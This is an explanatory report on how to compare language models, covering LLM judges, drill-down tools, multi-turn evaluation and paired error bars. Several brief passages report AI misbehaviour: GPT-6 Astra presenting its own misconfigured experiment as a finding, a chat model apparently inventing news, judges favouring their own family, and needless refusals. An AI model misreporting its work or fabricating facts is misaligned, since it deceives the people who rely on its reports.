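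Lexara mostly avoids the problem by scoring outputs one at a time. This also seems to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that this bias was much stronger when judges compared outputs in pairs than when the same judges scored them separately.

A judge from another model family can't favor its own outputs, and the evidence of family bias makes such a judge a sensible default, though it may be the wrong choice if it is much weaker. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of five judges from different families. The vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families. A panel costs several times as much as one judge, but may be worth it for a close decision between expensive models.

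The evidence for rubrics is weaker. Soumik had judges score answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. This rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most two points and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by eight points. It included no graded examples, so the results don't show whether the examples in Lexara's prompts help. Palani and Setlur didn't test the effect of those examples or of Lexara's instructions to ignore length. None of Soumik's procedures reduced length bias in every model.

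Asking the judge for reasoning before its verdict did better. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, and didn't lower any judge's agreement on either set. It seems to do little to reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning helps, and Pombal and colleagues found no improvement from greater reasoning effort on an instruction-following test.

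Showing users those reasons is a separate safeguard that none of these experiments tested. In Lexara's trial, explanations helped people see why a chart had lost marks. An explanation can reveal that the judge misread a criterion, but a fluent one can make a wrong score more convincing, and people may defer to it.

Of these safeguards, only a human-labeled sample shows how often the judge is wrong on the manager's own task. Stax and EvalGen both use human grades. The sample should include outputs from every configuration so that the manager can estimate the judge's error rate for each. Human grades are imperfect too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, even after the researchers excluded a third for poor quality.

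Labeling also takes a lot of time. To estimate a specificity of 0.6 to within about 12 points, the manager would need about 60 bad rewrites from model A. If 80% of A's rewrites are good, the manager would have to grade about 300 to find that many, and A's true rate of good rewrites could still be anywhere from 73% to 84%. Doing the same for model B would bring the total to 600 rewrites, which would take five hours at thirty seconds each. That could be worthwhile if the judge will go on to score thousands of emails from the same two models. But running thirty drafts three times through each model produces only 180 rewrites, and the manager could read them all in an hour and a half.

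## How do you get from an overall score to the turn that failed?

The shop manager can read every rewrite, but a company that compares two models on thousands of test cases has to drill down from the overall score to choose which outputs to read. In LLM Comparator, users can drill down to a pair of answers, while in Lexara they can reach a single turn of a conversation.

### From a win rate to a pair of answers

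In the setup Google describes for LLM Comparator, an LLM judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one of seven verdicts, from "A is much better" (worth 1.5) through a tie (0) to "B is much better" (−1.5). The judge does this several times, with the order of the answers reversed half the time, and the average is the score for that prompt. A score above 0.25 might count as a win for A, one below −0.25 as a win for B, and anything between as a tie.

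A histogram shows how these scores are spread, and the user can move the cutoff for a win. Suppose the judge's six verdicts on one prompt are three of "A is slightly better" (0.5 each), two ties and one "B is slightly better". The average is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0 - 0.5}{6} \approx 0.17,$$

which is a tie with a cutoff of 0.25 but a win for A with a cutoff of 0.1. If many prompts have scores like this one, the win rate says as much about the cutoff as about the models.

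Another panel divides the results into slices by type of prompt, such as coding or email writing. It gives each slice's average score and win rate with a 95% confidence interval, which is wide when the slice has few prompts. With enough slices, some will stand out by chance. A third panel groups the judge's reasons and counts how often each one favored A or B. Clicking a slice or a reason filters a table of prompts, which shows each prompt's two answers side by side with the words they share in green. Clicking a score opens the individual verdicts and the judge's explanations.

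In an example that Google adapted from real use, an engineer's new chat model beats the old one with a win rate of 54%. It does especially well on the news slice, where the judge's most common reason for preferring it is "is more detailed", followed by "provides more up-to-date information". The engineer then reads the answers and finds that the old model often just apologized for not having recent information. The new model hardly ever apologizes, so she suspects that it's inventing some of its news and asks a colleague to check. If she is right, the judge has been rewarding made-up facts, which she could not have discovered from the win rate or the list of reasons alone.

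### How LLM Comparator groups the judge's reasons

A thousand prompts with six verdicts each come with 6,000 explanations. LLM Comparator reduces them to about ten labels as follows:

1. For each prompt, a language model summarizes the explanations as short points, such as "is more concise". It uses only the explanations on the winning side, so if four verdicts favor A and two favor B, the reasons for preferring B disappear.
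2. A language model reads a sample of 200 points and proposes three to five labels.
3. The software computes an embedding for each label and each point. For the points, it averages the embeddings of three paraphrases. Otherwise "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" might end up together because their wording is so similar.
4. A point joins a label if their embeddings are similar enough, for example above 0.8 on the measure below. It can join several labels or none.
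5. The software drops labels that cover nearly the same points as another label.
6. The language model proposes more labels for the points left over, and the process repeats until there are ten.

The measure in step 4 is *cosine similarity*. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

Google tested this method on comparisons between ten pairs of older models. It used an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, to determine which points belonged under which labels. Its predictions matched human judgments on 91% of a sample of 800. The overlap between the method's assignments and the entailment model's averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Two standard grouping methods scored 0.43 and 0.19, although the one that scored 0.19 was at a disadvantage because it puts each point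 in exactly one group.

The ten labels covered only 43% of the judge's reasons, about the same as with the standard methods. Someone who read only this panel would miss the rest.

The labels also summarize the reasons the judge wrote, which may not be what determined its choice. A judge biased toward long answers could easily write "is more detailed". LLM Comparator offers some checks that don't rely on a model's explanation, such as counting the words in every answer or searching for a phrase. In the news example, the new model's answers were in fact longer.

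To see how people use all this, Google watched six of its own engineers, researchers and data scientists analyze a comparison they had recently run. Two began by reading examples closely, and one of them hid the scores and tried to guess them to check the judge. Three searched for faults they already knew about, such as needless refusals that begin "I'm sorry". Another started from a slice with an unusually high win rate, noticed that the judge's reasons mentioned conciseness, and counted words, which revealed several irrelevant answers of only one or two words.

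Google also surveyed 26 employees who had used the tool repeatedly. Eighteen said they often read individual answers, and 20 of the 24 who answered the question said the tool helped them tell two models apart with confidence. The respondents had chosen to keep using the tool, and neither study had a comparison group, so we don't know whether they found more problems than they would have with a spreadsheet.

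### Finding the lost filter in Lexara

In Lexara's results, each conversation expands into one row per turn. Palani and Setlur keep the overview hidden until every output has its scores, so that users don't settle on an early score. The overview then recommends a model and prompt, and summary cards show average scores for the charts, the written explanations and traditional text-matching measures. The next level breaks the results down by test-case labels, such as chart type or whether the model had to remember an earlier filter.

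One of the analysts asked an assistant to "Show only 2023 sales" and then typed "Now compare East vs. West", expecting the second chart to cover only 2023 too. When a model dropped the 2023 filter, the analyst had to start over.

Suppose the shop sells in four regions. In 2023, the East sold $120,000 and the West $150,000, but over all years the East is ahead by $410,000 to $380,000. The model gets the first chart right. Its second chart compares the two regions over all years, so it shows the wrong region in the lead. If the manager selected five chart metrics, Lexara's published formulas would give these scores:

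| Metric | Turn 1: "Show only 2023 sales" | Turn 2: "Now compare East vs. West" |
|---|---|---|
| Data fidelity | 100 | 0 |
| Chart type | 100 | 100 |
| Axis accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| Filter accuracy | 100 | 60 |
| Sort accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **100** | **72** |

With equal weights, the conversation scores 86.

The 60 for filter accuracy needs some explanation. The reference chart has two filters, one for the year and one for the regions, and the model's chart has only the second. Lexara divides the number of matching filters by the number of different filters in the two charts, then adds 10 points if the matching filters hold the same type of data:

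$$100 \times \frac{1}{2 + 1 - 1} + 10 = 60.$$

To find the cause, the manager would start from the 86 and unfold the conversation, where the second turn has the lower score. Expanding the chart score reveals a 0 for data fidelity, so the chart shows the wrong numbers, and a 60 for filter accuracy, which suggests why. Resting the pointer on the 60 brings up the expected and actual filters. The manager can also open a display that compares the two chart specifications line by line. In simplified form, it would look like this, with a minus sign beside the line that the model left out:

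```diff
  horizontal axis: Region
  vertical axis: Sales (sum)
  filter: Region is East or West
- filter: Year is 2023
```

The perfect filter score on the first turn shows that the model applied the year correctly at first and dropped it later. The manager can confirm this by putting the whole request in one message: "Compare East and West sales in 2023." If the model gets that right, it can make the chart but has trouble following the conversation.

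Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this check on a larger scale in *TurnFlow*. They took conversations that models consistently failed and put all of the user's facts and requests into a single prompt. Many of the failures disappeared, while conversations that the models had consistently passed were largely unaffected.

### When one bad turn spoils the next

Suppose the user now types "Break it down by quarter." The model builds on its second chart, again covers all years, and again scores 72. The average for the conversation falls to 81, and both low scores come from one mistake. A model that made two unrelated mistakes could get the same average but would need two fixes. It's also debatable whether the third turn is a separate failure, since a better model might have noticed that the year was missing.

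In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often earlier replies cause later failures. They selected 237 conversations in which a model did worse when it received a task in pieces than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's remaining messages and scored the new final answer. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result. Among tasks scored only as pass or fail, 48.4% had a replacement that turned a failure into a success.

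These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, all in conversations that had gone badly, so some of the improvements may be luck. Most individual replacements changed nothing. Still, other turns are often worth reading besides the one with the low score.

The manager could test the third turn separately by replacing the model's second reply with the reference answer. If the model then gets the third chart right, its original failure there came from the second reply. But this tests the model on a conversation it wouldn't have produced. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that lower-quality earlier replies changed models' scores but didn't usually change their ranking, which is reassuring for someone who only wants to pick the best model.

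Some conversations don't divide neatly into turns that can be scored separately. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) criticizes tests that score each turn as its own subtask, because users often reveal a single task gradually. For example, someone might ask for an apology email, then mention the order number, and then ask for fewer than 80 words. The final email should be judged on whether it meets all three requirements.

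A model can also fail by not connecting details that seem harmless separately. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with mental health support workers to write everyday conversations in which the user gives five hints of distress, none of them a crisis alone. When all five came in one message, four of the six models met the support workers' standards in 26–59% of conversations. When the hints were spread over 21 turns, those four did so in only 3–6%. The score at turn 21 shows the failure, but a reader has to reread the whole conversation to understand it.

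### Should every model get the same user messages?

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) distinguishes static tests, which fix the conversation or its next steps in advance, from interactive ones, in which the model's replies affect what happens next. Peart and colleagues chose fixed user messages so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the models. A fixed message, like one taken from a log, may not fit the reply before it. For example, "Now compare East vs. West" doesn't answer a model that has just asked whether "2023" means the financial year. Peart and colleagues limited this problem by writing messages that would get predictable replies, and then read 30 full conversations to check. All 30 were coherent, with a few small oddities, such as a user asking for help planning a trip after the model had declined to help with it.

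Replaying user messages recorded with one model can distort another model's results. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where one model had passed and another had failed, each in conversation with a simulated user. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. Giving the passing model the messages from the failing model's conversation turned 54.2% of passes into failures. Replaying a model's own recorded messages changed only 3.6% of results. A team that tests new models on user messages recorded with its old one may therefore be partly measuring how the old conversations went.

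The alternative is to have a language model play the user and respond to each model's replies. This is closer to real use, but each model gets a different conversation, and one may get an easier user. The simulated user can also give away the answer or forget a requirement. Chen and colleagues reduce these problems by using fixed rules to choose the user's next action, while a language model interprets the replies and writes the messages. Replacing the model that played the user changed pass rates by at most 4%.

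Even so, simulated users can be clumsy. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automatic checker found faults in 42.7% of 1,272 simulated messages. The most common was formulaic phrasing, which human readers didn't clearly mind, so the share with serious faults is probably lower. An overly agreeable simulated user would be worse for the manager, because it might accept the all-years chart without complaint. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that real users pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions with AI agents, judging by the words they used.

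Those complaints let the manager see how well a model recovers. One model might restore the missing year after a single "only 2023, please", while another might take four reminders. Lexara scores each turn in light of the conversation so far, but Palani and Setlur acknowledge that it doesn't measure how many turns a model needs to reach an acceptable chart or how often it corrects itself. The manager can count the turns by hand. A fixed script makes recovery harder to measure because it has to include the reminder for every model, even those that never dropped the year.

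### From the turn to the phrase

Even a single turn can be so long that a user who sees a score of 3 out of 5 has to search for the problem. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that attaches the judge's verdicts to pieces of the text. For each criterion, the judge picks out the relevant fragments, describes what each one does, and rates it positive or negative with a reason. In one of the shop's emails, the judge might label "We're sorry that order 4417 is late" as "apologizes for a specific problem" and rate it positive for courtesy. It might label "as we already told you" as "blames the customer" and rate it negative. The output's score is the share of its fragments rated positive, so three positive fragments and one negative one give 75%.

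From this score, the user can open a list of what the fragments do, then the full text with good fragments in green and bad ones in orange. Clicking on a fragment shows the judge's reason for its rating. Evalet also places the fragments from all outputs on a map, with similar functions close together and similar groups combined under broader headings. A dot marks a positive rating and a cross a negative one. A group with both may mean the judge is inconsistent. In Kim and colleagues' example, the judge rates the metaphor in one advertisement ("Illuminate your next chapter") positively but marks down another ("Calm is just a drop away!") as unoriginal. The user can then clarify the criterion or give the judge examples for the next evaluation.

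Kim and colleagues compared Evalet's method with a judge that gives each output a score from 1 to 5. On texts in which people had marked the errors, Evalet's method found 90% of the marked sentences and the ordinary judge found 84%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Evalet's method also picked the better of two answers 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the ordinary judge. On a set of difficult chat questions, however, the two picked the better answer only 56% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

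One weakness of the method is that it counts all fragments equally, so an email with nine helpful phrases and the wrong delivery date could score 90% for helpfulness. A missing delivery date is even harder to catch, because there are no words to highlight. The method can also judge a sentence out of context. When a user asked how to stab a balloon, it flagged parts of the answer as harmful.

In a user study, ten people with experience of language models reviewed 100 short horror stories and 100 advertisements, all written by GPT-4o mini. Each person used Evalet for one set and, for the other, a version that gave only an overall score and explanation per output. Both versions used the same underlying verdicts. In 15 minutes, people found 48% more problems with the judge's verdicts using the fragments than using the overall explanations (an average of 3.4 versus 2.3).

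People found an average of 2.7 problems in the stories and advertisements themselves with fragments and 3.6 without them, a difference that could be chance in such a small group. With fragments, they were more confident that they could fix the problems they found (5.1 against 3.0 out of 7). But they also opened fewer outputs in full, and some felt they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as whether a story held together. Evalet therefore looks more useful for checking the judge than as a substitute for reading the outputs.

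### Images, and the cost of more detail

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) extends drill-down to models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. It gives each explanation three scores from 0 to 1. *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. *Concept attribution* is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions. *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. Users filter a map of the examples by selecting a range on each score's histogram, then open an example to see the image and the evidence behind its scores.

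In one example, a model looked at a picture of a cow and a sheep and said that their relationship was symbiotic, when the right answer was competitive. Its explanation got a perfect 1 for concept attribution just for mentioning both animals. The contrastiveness score was more informative. After hiding the answer words, an entailment model gave the explanation a 0.915 probability of supporting "symbiotic" and 0.995 of supporting "competitive", so the score was

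$$\frac{0.915}{0.915 + 0.995} \approx 0.48.$$

The explanation supported the wrong answer slightly less than the right one. A user who saw only the perfect score would have no reason to open this example, but one who filtered for disagreements between the scores could find it quickly.

Hossain and colleagues had 16 people spend ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style version that had the same information but no interactive filters. Participants identified an average of 2.44 examples with possible problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the spreadsheet. They opened about the same number of examples in both, so the filters seem to have helped them choose ones that were more likely to look problematic. Nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

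The extra views also made ExCritique harder to learn. Some people found the map cluttered, and the average usability rating was 69.7 out of 100, slightly below the spreadsheet's 72.5. One of Evalet's users complained of too many colors, and a participant in Lexara's trial found the breakdown "almost too much at first". Hossain and colleagues expect people to get faster with practice, but a ten-minute session is too short to test this. A spreadsheet sorted by score may be enough for someone with thirty emails.

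## What can an overall score hide?

Suppose the shop manager tests two models, A and B, for the assistant that answers questions about the shop's sales. The test set has 80 single requests, such as "Show sales by region", and 20 conversations in which later requests build on earlier ones. A conversation passes only if the model gets every turn right.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-turn cases | 95% | 90% |
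| 20 multi-turn cases | 50% | 65% |
| **All 100 cases** | **86%** | **85%** |
| **If 60% of real use is multi-turn** | **68%** | **75%** |

A leads by one point on the test set, but B leads by seven on the mix of requests that people actually send. The overall score is a weighted average,

$$\text{overall} = (1 - m) \times \text{single-turn rate} + m \times \text{multi-turn rate},$$

where $m$ is the share of multi-turn cases. The models tie when $m$ is 25%. The test set has 20%, which is just low enough to put A ahead.

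Conversations take longer to write than single requests, so a test set can easily have too few of them. Palani and Setlur describe several comparison tools, including EvalLM and LLM Comparator, as designed for single-turn outputs, so the software doesn't always help. The manager can correct for the imbalance without writing a new test set by estimating $m$ from the assistant's logs and recomputing the average. If there are no logs yet, the manager can calculate the average for several values of $m$ and see where the ranking changes.

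### Weights on metrics and subjects

The weights on different metrics can reverse a ranking too. Suppose the manager also scores the written explanations out of 100, and A averages 70 while B averages 74. If pass rate and explanations have equal weight, B wins by 79.5 to 78. A wins only if the pass rate gets more than 80% of the weight.

A metric's influence on the overall score also depends on how many points it takes off for a failure. A chart that lacks the only color it needed still scores 80 on Lexara's encoding metric. In an equally weighted average, that failure lowers the overall score only a fifth as much as a 0 on another metric would.

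Published rankings have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a team that wants a model for programming might reasonably choose it despite its lower overall score. The scores can also change. In *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166, which is two points above Lee's figure. That difference is as large as the overall gap Lee gives between the two models.

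An overall score gives no weight to subjects the benchmark leaves out. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate to focus on fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. That is sensible for tracking those models, but the score is of little use to an estate agent choosing one. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

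### Is a one-point lead real?

The manager's 100 cases are only a sample of what people might ask, and a different sample could have put B ahead. To see how easily, it helps to count the cases on which the models gave different results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 77 | 9 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 6 |

On 83 cases, both models passed or both failed, so these cases give no reason to prefer either. A's lead comes from the other 17, of which A won 9 and the other model won 8, the closest split possible with 17 cases.

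Let $n$ be the number of cases, $a$ the number that only A passes and $b$ the number that only B passes. The lead is $(a-b)/n$, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{17 - \frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.041.$$

The standard error of A's lead is about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so A's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +9 points.

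This is a *paired* comparison, because it looks at both models' results on each case. An unpaired calculation uses only the two pass rates:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.050.$$

That would be right if A and B had answered different questions, since one might have received an easier set. Here they answered the same ones, so an unusually hard case usually lowers both scores and doesn't affect the gap. The more often they agree, the more pairing helps. If A and B kept their pass rates but disagreed on only five cases, split 3 to 2, the paired standard error would be 2.2 points, while the unpaired one would still be 5.

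Models tend to find the same things hard. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly succeeded and failed on the same experiments. The cases where two models get different results are the most useful for finding out how the models differ. The manager's test has 17 of these, few enough to read in an afternoon.

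Repeating each case reduces the error further, because some disagreements in a single run are due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2 points. More runs can't remove the uncertainty from having only 164 problems.

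A separate error bar for each model doesn't settle which one is better. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also reports results on a second benchmark, APEX-Agents, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% ± 3.9 and Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1. If these are 95% intervals, the unpaired interval for the 4.6-point gap is about ±5.7, so either model could be better. A paired interval might be narrow enough to show that Gemini is better, but readers can't calculate it from the two published ranges.

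The manager shouldn't conclude that A and B are equally good either. To show that they are, the manager would need to decide beforehand the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then run enough cases for the whole interval to fit inside that limit. With a limit of 3 points, this would take more than 700 cases, even if the models were equal. If A's one-point lead is real, it would take about 6,800 cases for the lead to reach twice its standard error. A manager who wouldn't care about a one-point difference can skip the extra cases and choose the cheaper model.

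The leads within each group are uncertain too. Suppose that of the 17 cases with different results, A alone passed six single requests and three conversations, and B alone passed two single requests and six conversations. B's 15-point lead on conversations then has a standard error of about 15 points. Those 20 conversations get 60% of the weight in the reweighted score, so B's seven-point lead on that score has a standard error of about 9 points. The manager knows that the right choice may depend on the mix, but can't yet be sure that B is better for the real one. With 400 cases in the real proportions and the same pass rates, the standard error would fall to just under 3 points, and a seven-point lead would be fairly convincing.

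### How error bars come out too small

These formulas assume that cases are independent, but repeated runs of the same request aren't, and neither are turns in the same conversation. If the manager runs 100 cases three times and treats them as 300, the standard error could be 42% too small, because the model may give much the same answer each time. Counting 20 six-turn conversations as 120 independent cases could make it 59% too small.

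*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) warns that proper standard errors for repeated samples can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each case before calculating the standard error, so that 100 cases still count as 100 data points.

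*A Calibrated Instrument* also uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model, where there can't be a real difference. The manager could run A twice and compare the results as if they came from two models. If the first run scores 86% and the second 84%, a one-point lead over B is little reason to prefer A. But a null test on the same 100 cases only shows how much the answers vary between runs. A model that gave the same answers every time would show no gap, but the choice of cases could still have favored it.

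### Passing once and passing every time

An average pass rate also leaves out how consistently a model succeeds. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each run and its failures are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%.$$

Two models can have the same average pass rate of 90% but differ in how consistently they pass each case. One might pass the same 90% of cases every time and always fail the rest, so it succeeds three times in a row on 90% of them. Another might fail at random, so it succeeds three times in a row on fewer. The difference matters to someone who uses the assistant every week, because they can learn to avoid requests that always fail but not ones that fail at random.

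The same thing happens within conversations. A model that gets each turn right 95% of the time completes six turns without a mistake about 74% of the time, again if failures are independent. If all 20 of the manager's conversations have six turns, A's 50% pass rate corresponds to about 89% of turns correct and B's 65% to about 93%. A tool that averaged over turns would show a gap of 4 points instead of 15. In practice, one mistake often causes another, so the failures fall in fewer conversations, and more conversations can be flawless than the turn average would imply.

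A small leaderboard for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, shows how much a model's score depends on the definition of success. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 programming tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks (95%) at least once. If each task had three runs, it must have solved either 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time. The other two models in the top three, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, succeeded in 58 and 57 runs. Kryukov and Petrov named Fable 5.1 the new best partly because all its runs cost $75, against $120 for Opus 5. Price is a sensible way to choose between models this close in accuracy.

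Google researchers tested consistency on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model counts as consistent on a family only if it succeeds across repeated attempts and across the variants.

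The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models looked almost identical under an even easier standard, which required only one success in a family. Twelve representative models all scored at least 98.5% by that measure, although their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

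Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary requests. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text ones. The shop's emails contain no pictures, so the manager can expect fewer of these failures, but a sales assistant that has to read charts might be more prone to them.

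The right standard depends on what happens after the model answers. If an employee reads three rewrites and sends the best, one good rewrite is enough. If the software sends the first rewrite straight to the customer, the manager needs a model that succeeds every time.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

A test can have plenty of cases and still measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared the two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The results were graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models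 met the full standard on any task.

An earlier round of the test suggests some reasons for the difference. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also involves gathering context and using judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

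A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on a grading list, which could be mostly the easy ones. Hong and colleagues point out that a human's work at that level would go back for revision, so all of these tasks still count as failures. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it was reasonable for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the average and makes the score a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

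The hand-graded test is also small. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round had 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average gap of 17 points would have a standard error of about 7.5. Fable 5.2 would probably still be ahead, but by an uncertain amount. The tasks also come from a single research group, so they show what a tie on an index can hide, but they don't establish which model the shop should buy.

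### Finding differences that aren't there

Someone who distrusts overall scores may go too far the other way and search the slices until a difference turns up. Suppose A and B are equally good at everything. The manager divides a large test set into 20 separate slices and tests each at the 5% level, which means that a slice with no real difference has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is

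$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The manager might find that A is "worse at questions about garden furniture" and think of a plausible reason, such as the odd product names. Many tools make this mistake easy because the user can sort the slices by score and click on the most extreme one.

Small slices are especially easy to misread. Suppose the manager's 100 cases fall into 20 slices of five. Even if every case were a coin toss between the models, one of them would win all five cases in 1 slice out of 16 on average, so a slice where B wins all five is weaker evidence than it looks. A common correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of slices, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20. To meet that threshold, a slice needs at least ten cases where the models' results differ, even if they all favor the same model. The correction is strict and will miss some real differences,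 so it is more useful for deciding which differences to announce than which to investigate.

It's safer to name a few slices before looking at the results. The manager has a good reason to separate conversations from single requests, because models often lose track of earlier turns and the logs contain both. Naming slices in advance reduces the number of comparisons but doesn't make each one more precise, so B's 15-point lead on 20 conversations would still be weak evidence.

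The best way to check an unexpected difference is to test it on new cases. With 100 new conversations and the same rates of disagreement, the standard error would fall from about 15 points to about 6.5, and a 15-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap will probably shrink, because the most extreme-looking slices are often those where luck exaggerated a real difference. If there's no time to write new cases, the manager can split the existing ones in half, look for any differences in one half, and test only the most promising one on the other.

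The same kind of luck affects which of many configurations scores best. The earlier Lexara comparison had nine configurations with 12 responses each. If all nine had a true pass rate of 80% and every response were independent, the winner would score about 95% on average. Running the winner and the runner-up again on new cases would give a fairer estimate of their pass rates.

### What overall scores are good for

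An overall score is less affected by this kind of luck because it uses all the cases. In the manager's test, its standard error is 4 points, against 15 for the conversations alone. It also stops one memorable failure from deciding the choice. An employee who remembers A confusing the East with the West may want to reject A, but the overall score shows that B fails about as often.

Overall scores work best when the gap is large. If a third model passed 60% of the single requests and 30% of the conversations, it would lose to both A and B under any mix of the two. The manager could drop it without reading hundreds of answers, which can save a lot of time when there are ten candidates. Overall scores also help the manager notice problems after an update, as long as the cases, weights and metrics stay the same. If A falls from 86% to 60% overnight, the manager can tell that it needs attention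 even if the weights are imperfect.

*CogGym* offers another reason not to dismiss overall scores. Many of the same experiments are hard for all the leading models, so the models' order is more stable than their absolute scores. A ranking can therefore be useful even when the percentages don't predict how often a model will succeed in practice. But that stability helps least when two models are nearly tied, as A and B are.

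### Which tools show the uncertainty?

*evalci* notes that researchers have mostly reported evaluation scores without error bars. Among the low-code tools, LLM Comparator is the clearest exception because it shows intervals for slices. Its scores are also paired from the start. However, the interval for one slice isn't adjusted for the other slices a user scans. EvalLM marks close scores with a question mark, but this doesn't indicate whether the lead would hold on other cases.

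*evalci* is a Python library that calculates intervals from a table of individual results. It is meant to make decades-old statistical methods easy to apply to language models. The manager would need a programmer to run it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences between models and the standard errors of those differences, along with each model's score. It also advises against changing the temperature just to make results less variable. If the shop's assistant will run at a higher temperature, a steadier result at temperature zero could describe behavior that customers never see.

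The manager can calculate a paired interval in a spreadsheet, provided that the tool exports a score for each case:

1. Put each case on its own row, with A's score in one column and B's in another. Use 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If there were several runs, use the average for that case.
2. Subtract B's score from A's in a third column.
3. Average the third column to get the lead.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the third column by the square root of the number of rows to get the standard error.

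For A and B, this gives a lead of 1 point and a standard error of about 4, the same as the formula gives. The method also works for scores from 0 to 100, and for conversations if each one has a single row. With few rows, the interval is rough, and if the models never disagree, the spreadsheet gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. The method also assumes every score is correct, so it doesn't correct for an LLM judge that is more lenient toward one of the models.

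## Do these tools lead to better choices, or to too much trust in scores?

People who use these tools often feel surer of their decisions, but the studies of ChainForge, EvalLM and Lexara don't show that users end up with better models or prompts. To measure that, researchers would need to know which choice was right. In most of these studies, they recorded what people did and asked them how they felt.

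### Choosing a model in ChainForge

The 21 people who chose an email-rewriting model in ChainForge's laboratory study split 8, 7 and 6, about as evenly as if they had picked at random. Arawjo and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no single right answer, to match the ambiguity of real decisions, so we can't tell from the split whether ChainForge helps people choose well.

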